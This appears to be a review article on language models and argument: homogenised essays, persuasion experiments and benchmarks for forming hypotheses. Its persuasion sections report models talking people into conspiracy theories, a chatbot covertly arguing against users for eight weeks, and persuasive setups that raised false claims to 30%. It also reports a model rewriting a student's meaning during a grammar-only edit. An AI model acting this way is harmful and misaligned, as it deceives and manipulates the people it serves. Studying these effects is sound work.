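Kim and colleagues also tested whether six tools that developers use to score writing favour common arguments. Two were reward models, programs trained on human preference data to predict which responses people would like. Developers can use these models to steer post-training. Three were LLM judges, one of which scored the quality of an argument on 15 dimensions. The last was a reward model for creative writing.

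The researchers first compared essays with a unique main argument to essays whose main argument someone else in the debate had also made. All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, though the creative-writing evaluator's preference was not statistically significant for human-written essays. They then compared the essays in 550 pairs where a person and a model had made the same main argument. Both general reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate, the argument-quality judge in 96% of debates, and the other two judges in 89%. The creative-writing evaluator had no clear preference.

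The evaluators may still have been right, since some arguments are common because they are strong, and a model's essay may be easier to follow than a contributor's. No people took part in these comparisons, so they do not show which essays human readers would choose. But training on these scores would push a model towards common arguments.

### When people write with a model

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most research on this subject compares text written entirely by people with text written entirely by models, though many people write with a model's help. It cites, for example, a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

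Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model generate a large part of the essay. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. (This is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points.)

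Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than those of people who wrote alone. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. People who used the model mainly to look things up or get advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

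The study gave a random subset of participants access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and that alone would make heavy users' essays more neutral. The study cannot separate this from the effect of the model itself.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues largely avoids the problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Some of this shift remained even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

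In one published example, a student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion it kept.

### Putting a number on originality

Inoshita and colleagues tried to measure originality directly. They compared 1,375 essays by middle and high school students with 1,000 by models, on car-free cities and the American Electoral College. The models (PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini) are all several generations old. The measure has four parts, and higher scores mean rarer or deeper arguments.

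| Part | What it measures | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim rarity | How far each claim is from the five most similar claims | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| Evidence rarity | The same distance for examples, data and citations | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Structural rarity | How unusual the number and arrangement of the parts are | 4.99 | 4.80 |
| Depth | Layers of reasoning, and objections that receive an answer | 5.09 | 5.16 |

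Claim rarity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity to those five claims, and the models' claims were only about a fifth as rare as the students'. The models could build arguments close to the students' in structure and depth, with reasons, objections and replies, but they used much more familiar claims.

The overall score is less informative. The researchers standardise the four parts, average them, and multiply the result by a score between 0 and 1 for coherence and logic, to stop illogical essays from scoring well. But after standardising, an essay of below-average originality has a negative score, which poor logic moves closer to zero. An unoriginal essay at −1 would stay at −1 if its logic were perfect and rise to −0.5 if its logic were poor. The students and models had almost identical overall scores, but because of this flaw, those scores are weak evidence about either group.

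Inoshita and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity, which they interpret as a trade-off between writing well and being original. The models scored 0.998 for quality and the students 0.609. If the correlation covers both groups together, the gaps between them in quality and rarity would alone produce a correlation of about −0.64. The reported correlation would then be weak evidence that a student who reasons more coherently makes less original claims. The researchers also did not check their measure against the judgement of human experts.

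### Hedging words and firm positions

Earlier comparisons focused on style. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4 on topics such as fox hunting, boxing and the lottery. It counted the devices a writer uses to address the reader, including "we", direct questions and personal asides. The students used 16.99 of these per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 5.40. The students asked 134 questions and made 91 asides, while GPT-4 asked 6 questions and made no asides.

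The instructions may explain part of the difference. On transport, Jiang and Hyland asked GPT-4 for 16 persuasive essays in an academic style without saying who would read them. They also caution that using more of these devices does not necessarily make an essay better, and published research articles contain fewer of them than either group's essays.

These results seem to conflict with *Argument Collapse* on hedging. In *Taking a stance*, which appears to study the same essays, Jiang and Hyland (2026) found that GPT-4 used far fewer hedging words than the students (7.46 per 1,000 words against 21.25). It also used fewer words that express certainty, such as "obviously" (3.05 against 9.88). More than a third of the students' hedges were the word "would", which often describes what a policy would do rather than expressing doubt. Without it, the students still hedged nearly twice as often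 as GPT-4.

Counting softening phrases and judging whether a text takes a side measure different things. "I think we should probably ban fox hunting" takes a side despite its two softening phrases, while a model can avoid taking one in a confident sentence such as "Fox hunting raises questions of both tradition and animal welfare." GPT-4 is also much older than the models that Kim and colleagues tested.

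In SciTechDaily's *Why ChatGPT's Essays Don't Fool the Experts* (2025), Hyland described the ChatGPT essays as less persuasive than the students'. But his study with Jiang counted words and phrases, and did not measure whether the essays changed readers' minds.

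## Whether the arguments persuade people, and why

To find out whether an argument changes minds, researchers ask people for their opinion before and after they read or hear it. In a typical experiment, each person rates a statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chats with a model that argues for it, and rates it again. A control group chats about something unrelated, because opinions can drift without any argument. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the first group finishes at 55 and the control group at 45, the effect is 10 points. That could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

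A persuasive argument need not be sound or new. An argument is sound if its grounds are true and its warrants justify the step to the claim, and new if nobody has made it before. An argument for moving the parking that cited an invented study of twenty streets could win over the city council. The familiar point that shops depend on customers who drive could also persuade them. Persuasion experiments measure the change in opinion, and some also check the facts, but they rarely assess whether an argument is new. A model could therefore do well in these experiments with the narrow range of arguments that Kim and colleagues found.

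### Early results with chatbots

In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that conversations with a model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a model could also talk people into such theories. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened this effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

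In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. These points measure how people felt about a candidate. The conversations seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

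### Does it help to know the reader?

Many people expected language models to be especially persuasive because they can tailor their arguments to each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people argue an assigned side in a short online debate against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

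With this information, GPT-4 raised by 81% the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, but the confidence interval ran from −16% to +77%, so it may have had no advantage. Human debaters did not clearly benefit from the information.

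Much larger experiments found only a small benefit from personalising messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models about 707 political positions. Personalising the messages added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

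The larger experiments are the better guide to how much tailoring helps. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, and the confidence interval for their 81% estimate runs from 26% to 161%. They also told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage. Tailoring may matter more when a model has so little room for evidence, but they did not test this.

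### Models against skilled persuaders

IBM's Project Debater, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, assembled arguments from text it retrieved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that such early systems could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. In experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, they compared newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, with several groups of people.

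The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The most persuasive of them could win £1,000. They chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
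|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in any group had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

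The models had a great advantage in speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. These restricted models also averaged more turns per conversation, 6.4 to the debaters' 4.7. The models' lead therefore doesn't show that any single point they made was better than a debater's. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so a campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

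In another test by the same team, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### After the conversation, and outside the experiment

Most of the persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

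People in these experiments were also paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A separate group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

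Velez and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. For comparison, they cite an average of 0.45 across nine trials of conversations about conspiracy theories. In a vote on an income of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

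The covert version had few chances to persuade users, however well it could argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two approaches, because the researchers measured the single conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

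### Why more facts persuade

In their *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested which kinds of argument worked by randomly assigning the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Moral appeals did worse than that simple instruction.

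The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all versions of the experiment, and 75% among models that their developers had post-trained. A tenfold increase in computing for pre-training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training.

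A correlation like this could arise because persuasive models happen to mention more facts. Lin and colleagues' election experiments provide more direct evidence. Waldron reports that models became far less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. Waldron also describes an experiment in which a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought it was a human expert, so much of the effect must have come from the messages themselves.

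The comparison with skilled persuaders also links persuasiveness to the number of claims made, but suggests that other factors matter too. Across its 13 groups of persuaders, including several versions of the models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect. That figure is for group averages, and the effect of one conversation on one person would be much harder to predict. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, and those held to human speed made about 12. The coached debaters made between four and five, judging from the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed models. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones or explained why they mattered.

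It is unclear why arguments with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the point a particular person cares about. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering the items on it, in which case they would be persuaded without reasoning from the facts.

### What happens to accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. The instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

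Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average across the experiments | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in the most persuasive kind. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 5 to 16.

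The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told Science News that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. In one test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims help persuade people.

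Listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the comparison with skilled persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined questions with right answers. In one experiment, an assistant shifted people by 39 percentage points even when it argued against a correct belief they held confidently. When people got feedback showing the assistant was unreliable, its effect in conversation fell to 24 points. Participants earned nothing for answering correctly, so they may have checked less carefully than they would when a mistake has consequences for them.

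### How close this comes to summarising

If language models persuade mainly by supplying facts, persuading is closer to summarising than it first appears. A model can recall what people have already written, pick out the parts that favour one side and present them clearly, without an idea of its own. It can have much of its effect without answering objections. In the *Science* experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model added 3.6 points.

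However, a summary has to represent its source fairly, including the parts that don't suit the writer. Rand points out in Waldron's article that a case made only of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. "Takings rose on Castle Street after the bus lane opened" is true, but a councillor who never hears about Mill Street may conclude that bus lanes are good for shops. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately would find nothing wrong. The accuracy figures above measure whether an argument's claims are true, not whether they support its conclusion, so even a score of 100% would not show that the argument was sound.

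Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies did best, at 23.7. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, but with only eight strategies, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship between the two effects.

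One explanation is that the conversations changed the opinions of people who disagreed, while most of the signatures came from people who already agreed. Someone who already supports a petition may need a reminder to sign it more than another reason to support it. This would also explain why all eight strategies worked fairly well.

Persuasion also depends on whether people trust the speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, even though it was defending views that academic economists agree on.

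### When the reader is an expert

An expert already knows many of the facts and can recognise what an argument leaves out. The experiments with the public provide weak evidence of how much this matters. In the comparison with skilled persuaders, the models' lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The models still had a clear lead with the second group, but its members were not necessarily experts.

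Lawyers write to persuade judges and other lawyers, so law is a natural place to look for expert readers. Curran, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasive Legal Writing Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write four essays for a postgraduate exam in legal theory at the University of Melbourne. Four experienced graders marked them alongside four essays by two students, one above average and one in the middle of the class. The graders did not know that a model had written any of the essays.

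GPT-4's median grade was H3 ("competent"), one grade below the students' H2B ("good"). It scored slightly better for argument and structure than for knowledge and for critical analysis. The graders knew the subject, and although one called an essay "well argued", others complained of "thin understanding" and a "lack of theoretical depth".

This study is weak evidence about what models can do now, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the study has only 16 grades. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4 for footnotes, because they expected it to invent sources. The students' essays were full of accurate footnotes, and the graders noticed the difference. In earlier tests that Curran and colleagues review, GPT-4's essays scored higher than those of high-school students writing in a second language, while its grades on six law exams at the University of Maryland ranged from C− to B.

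Inventing sources can hurt an argument more with experts than with the public. Curran and colleagues cite Michael Kirby, a former judge of Australia's High Court, who called credibility an advocate's "most priceless possession". A judge who looks up a case and finds it doesn't exist has reason to doubt the rest of the submission, whereas a participant in a ten-minute online chat seldom has the time or motive to look anything up.

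Grades also do not measure persuasion directly. An examiner can give high marks to an essay on judicial power while rejecting its conclusion, or low marks to one they agree with. Curran and colleagues did not ask the graders for their views on judicial power before and after reading, so the study does not show whether the essays changed any of their minds.

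## Tests of forming hypotheses from incomplete evidence

Persuasion experiments can rely on readers' opinions, but opinion alone can't settle whether a hypothesis is good. Researchers who test models on forming hypotheses have mainly used three designs to tell good answers from bad. The table applies each to the city council's puzzle about bus lanes and shop takings.

| Design | How it would work for the bus lanes | What it cannot show |
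|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | The researchers invent records for 500 streets where takings fall only if parking disappears, and ask the model what affects takings | Whether the model could explain real streets, where nobody knows the rule |
| Retraced discovery | They take a published study of parking and trade, hide its findings and ask the model to predict them | Whether a different answer would also have been good |
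| Open-ended | They give the model the council's three studies, ask for explanations worth checking, and have a judge compare these with rival explanations | Whether any of the explanations is true |

### Finding a rule hidden in data

Liu, Huang and colleagues built 194 datasets for *HypoBench* (2025, revised February 2026). For most of them, they chose a rule and generated examples that follow it. One group of datasets describes college applicants and whether each got in. The hidden rule might be that the college admits students with an A in maths and rejects everyone else. The model sees the applicants and the outcomes, and has to state the rule in words. Other datasets embed the relevant facts in prose, so the model must first work out, for example, which political views a tweet expresses.

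For the invented rules, the researchers calculate a discovery rate, which multiplies the share of relevant features that the model finds by how accurately it describes their effects. Suppose admission depends on four things: maths grade, English grade, publications and recommendation letters. A model mentions all but the English grade. It is right about maths (1), half right about publications (0.5) and wrong about letters (0). Its discovery rate is

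3/4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.375.

With one relevant feature and no complications, a DeepSeek reasoning model recovered 93.8% of the rules and GPT-4o mini recovered 75.0%. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the outcomes lowered these rates to 40.0% and 36.2%. Adding irrelevant facts, such as whether an applicant's parent attended the college, lowered the original rates to 38.3% and 41.7%. The models had little trouble with rules that chained together two conditions, such as "an A in maths and at least one publication", but even the best model recovered only 38.8% of rules with more conditions.

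OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model though now several generations old, also struggled with the harder versions. On 11 datasets it found 99% of the relevant features but scored only 0.52 for describing their effects. The discovery rate doesn't penalise wrong hypotheses, and the researchers asked o3 for 20 per dataset, so finding nearly every feature is less impressive than it sounds. The score for effects is less reliable than the discovery rate because GPT-4o did the marking. It came within one point of human annotators on a five-point scale 78% of the time, compared with 97% between two human annotators.

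A model can sometimes guess a rule without using the data. When Liu and colleagues gave the models only a description of the task, the models still recovered more than half of the simplest rules about college admission. To check whether the models were using the data or relying on their expectations, the researchers reversed the rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. Three of the four models still found the simple reversed rules, but the average discovery rate for complex reversed rules was below 15%.

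Seven of HypoBench's tasks use real data, such as pairs of tweets where the model has to explain why one got more retweets. Nobody knows the true rule in these tasks, so the researchers measured how accurately a model could predict new cases using the hypotheses. The best hypotheses gave 78.0% accuracy on data from new sources, about the same as a small model trained directly on many examples (77.3%). On data from the original sources, the trained model was more accurate (84.7% compared with 76.0%). It had evidently learned patterns that the hypotheses missed, although some of these may have been quirks of the sources.

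### Judging an explanation by its predictions

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can propose a mechanism that explains how something happens, such as molecules gradually blocking a catalyst. They took mechanisms from papers in 14 fields and turned them into equations. They ran each set of equations on conditions from an unrelated real dataset, which kept the irregularities of real measurements, and replaced any terms that might reveal the mechanism.

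An agent analyses the resulting data and writes an explanation. A second model is given only that explanation and predicts whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same after a change in conditions that the agent never encountered. Because the score depends on these predictions, two explanations in different words can score equally well.

| Explanation given to the second model | Correct predictions, easy tasks | Correct predictions, hard tasks |
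|---|---|---|
| A description of the true mechanism | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's hypothesis | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| An explanation that belongs to another task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol worked out a good part of the mechanisms, but on hard tasks its explanations were only 11 points better than irrelevant ones. Claude Sonnet 5's explanations were worse than irrelevant ones, though unfinished tasks may account for some of that. The agents had 30 minutes per task, and Xie and colleagues scored a missing answer as if there were no explanation. Depending on the setup, between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks had no valid answer.

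In a smaller test, the researchers gave agents a summary of the patterns in the data, and scores rose by 10 points. The agents had therefore been missing useful evidence as well as struggling to explain it.

### Retracing a published discovery

Invented data can show whether a model recovers a rule, but few scientific discoveries begin with a tidy table of examples. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchBench*, start from 1,386 published papers in 12 disciplines. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research background, b, with one or more inspirations, i, from elsewhere:

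h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ).

One example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which had multi-layer logistic regression as its background and the chain rule from calculus as its inspiration. Swanson's idea about fish oil fits the same pattern. An automated system extracted each paper's question, background, inspirations and hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked the extractions for 62 papers and found major errors in 8% of them.

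Forming a hypothesis is split into three separate tasks: finding the inspirations, composing a hypothesis from them, and ranking candidate hypotheses. To test the first, the researchers hid a paper's true inspirations among wrong ones: a third closely related to the paper, a third from the same discipline and a third from other disciplines. When GPT-4o could choose only 4% of the list, about three papers, its choices included a true inspiration 45.7% of the time. When it could choose 20%, the figure was 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 37.9% and 75.9%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

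These results are far above chance, but choosing from a list is easier than Swanson's task, because he had no list that included fish oil. The models' wrong choices were mostly closely related papers, so they may have been choosing partly by topic. Evidence on the other two tasks, composing and ranking, is less clear. The published paper describes the models as good at these too, while the preprint, *ResearchBench* (2025), concludes that they are only moderate at both.

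The formula also treats discovery as combination. It has no obvious place for what Boden calls transformation, such as Kekulé's ring structure for benzene.

### Revealing a study in stages

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) tests how much information a model needs about a study to predict its result. The model first receives only the topic and the research question. The second stage adds the null hypothesis, and the third adds the experimental procedure. At each stage, the model writes one sentence predicting the finding.

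GPT-5 splits the prediction and the real finding into separate claims and marks each comparison as agreement (1), unrelated (0) or contradiction (−1). Each prediction gets an F1 score from 0 to 1, which is high only if the predicted claims are right and cover most of the findings. A model's final score is the area under the curve of its average F1 across the three stages, with a maximum of 2.

| Model | F1, question only | F1, with null hypothesis | F1, with procedure too | Final score |
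|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.44 |

One study found that treating plant fibres with a natural potash salt before adding them to plastic worked better than the usual treatment with sodium hydroxide. Given only the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the usual treatment would give greater strength, and scored 0. GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be as good or slightly better, but added that too harsh a treatment would do harm, which the study had not reported, and scored 0.5. Given all the details, Gemini scored 0.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 1.0.

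Giving a model the null hypothesis helps it much more than giving it the procedure, perhaps because the null hypothesis names the treatment and the outcome, which reveals most of the answer. Lew and colleagues also had GPT-5 extract each study's question, null hypothesis and results so that the results would reject the null hypothesis. A model could therefore do well by predicting an effect, and the test shows little about whether it can predict when there will be no effect.

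The 45 papers are a mixed group too. Several are reviews with no experiment of their own, and a study of patients on mechanical ventilation appears under "mechanical materials", apparently because of a keyword search. The differences between models are small compared with the differences between papers.

### Answers in the training data, and answers missing from the mark scheme

If the answer to a test question was in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model might recall a finding when it appears to infer it. Invented rules avoid this problem, although the guesses about college admission show that a model can still get the answer from general knowledge. Tests based on published papers depend on the papers being newer than the training data. ResearchBench uses papers from 2024 onwards to limit overlap with the tested models' training data, but some overlap is still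 possible, and the models of late 2026 were probably trained on many of these papers. Its automated system can replace them with newer ones. Lew and colleagues use only papers from the previous six months and do not let the models search the web. Even then, a preprint or conference talk may have revealed the result earlier.

Matching answers against a reference causes a different problem, because the most original hypotheses are the least likely to appear in a mark scheme. The method therefore penalises the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a published study attributes a street's lower takings to lost parking, while a model proposes that the bus lane blocked deliveries. The model might be right about many streets, but a marker with only the published answer would give it no marks.

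*Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that a hypothesis can also make the opposite mistake, naming the right variables but getting the direction, size or conditions of the effect wrong. It addresses this by simulating worlds with several causes, which are known to the evaluator but hidden from the model. This allows for more than one correct answer, though only in simulated worlds.

### HypoArena: many acceptable answers

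HypoArena, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, released in July 2026, uses real cases and has no fixed list of correct answers. It contains 988 cases in biomedicine, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, IT failures and accident investigation. The researchers built and judged them as follows:

1. They collected documents by experts, such as journal articles, company filings with analysts' commentary, and official accident reports.
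2. A GPT-5.4 agent turned each document into a background text without its conclusions. For an accident, it kept the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, and removed the probable cause and any wording that assigned blame. For a scientific paper, it also drew on earlier literature.
3. The agent extracted the experts' hypotheses, with supporting evidence, as a reference that the tested models could not see.
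4. A second agent checked whether the background gave the hypotheses away, whether they were faithful to the document, and whether the evidence supported them. It sent failures back for revision.
5. Each of 15 models read the background and proposed one hypothesis for a scientific case, or several for the other kinds.
6. An LLM judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two entries at a time, then compared them again in the opposite order. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turned the results into ratings.

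The judge assessed whether each hypothesis rests on facts in the background, whether it goes beyond restating them, and whether the evidence justifies it. The judge also assessed how much ground a set of hypotheses covers, how distinct the hypotheses are, and how useful they would be to an investigator.

The reference competed anonymously and came fourth with a rating of 1591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1653) and GPT-5.4 (1631). The other twelve models ranked below it, from Kimi K2.6 (1583) to Kimi K2.5 (1290). It came second in accident investigation, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ninth in social science.

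The reference's position depends heavily on the judging method, so it is not strong evidence that three models form better hypotheses than experts.

| Method | Judge | Place of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | Seed 2.0 Pro | 4th of 16 |
| Comparing pairs | MiMo V2 Pro | 7th of 16 |
| Comparing pairs, with each model entered in two versions | Seed 2.0 Pro | 8th of 31 |
| Marks from 1 to 5, same 31 entries | Seed 2.0 Pro | 1st of 31 |

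The same judge preferred several models to the reference in direct comparisons, but gave the reference the highest marks. The marks were bunched near the top of the scale, so they do not distinguish well between good entries. Zhong and colleagues therefore rely on the comparisons, but they could not determine why the two methods disagree.

The reference is also GPT-5.4's reconstruction of what the experts wrote, limited to claims that the stripped-down background could support. The experts had more evidence and were writing a paper or a report, whereas the models were answering the question on which the judge would mark them. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, on cases that it had helped to write.

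The judge doesn't check which hypothesis was right. Accident investigators often establish a probable cause, but a set of hypotheses that doesn't include it could still win by being broad, distinct and well argued.

Experts checked some of the judging by making 1,500 comparisons in three subjects. The researchers measured how closely the experts' ranking of models matched the judge's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Overall, τ was 0.90, which means that about 95% of pairs of models were in the same order. It was 0.97 for financial analysis and 0.85 for social science, but only 0.53 for biomedicine, where about 77% of pairs were in the same order.

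That is good evidence for how the models rank in finance and social science. However, the experts did not rank the reference, so their rankings do not show whether models beat it. Agreement is also weaker on individual cases, with the two LLM judges giving the same verdict on only 66% of comparisons.

Some of the IT failure reports in HypoArena may have been in the models' training data. The researchers used only recent documents for most subjects but set no date limit for the 146 IT failures, arguing that a model is unlikely to have memorised such specific incidents. However, many of the reports come from well-known public collections.

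### Whether plausible hypotheses are true

One way to test whether a model's hypotheses are true is to ask it about findings published after its training. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did this with a test called TruthHypo. The test used 2,024 pairs, each a gene and either a chemical, a disease or another gene. The model had to say whether the first raises or promotes the second, lowers or inhibits it, or has no relation to it. The true relationships came from papers published from 2024 onwards, and more than one paper had to report each relationship.

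GPT-4o answered 61.8% of questions correctly from memory, and 67.0% when given earlier papers and a database of known relationships. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.2% from memory and fell to 39.6% with the same help. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair would score about 41%. The models were better at detecting that two things were connected than at identifying how, and a hypothesis with the wrong direction of effect could lead a laboratory to pursue a drug that makes a disease worse.

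The test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers tried to keep out old knowledge by removing relationships that had appeared in papers from before 2023. As they describe it, this filter would let through a relationship that one paper reported in 2023 and others repeated in 2024, and the models could have learned it in training. Second, "no relation" means only that the database contains none, so a model could lose marks for correctly predicting a connection that scientists have not yet found.

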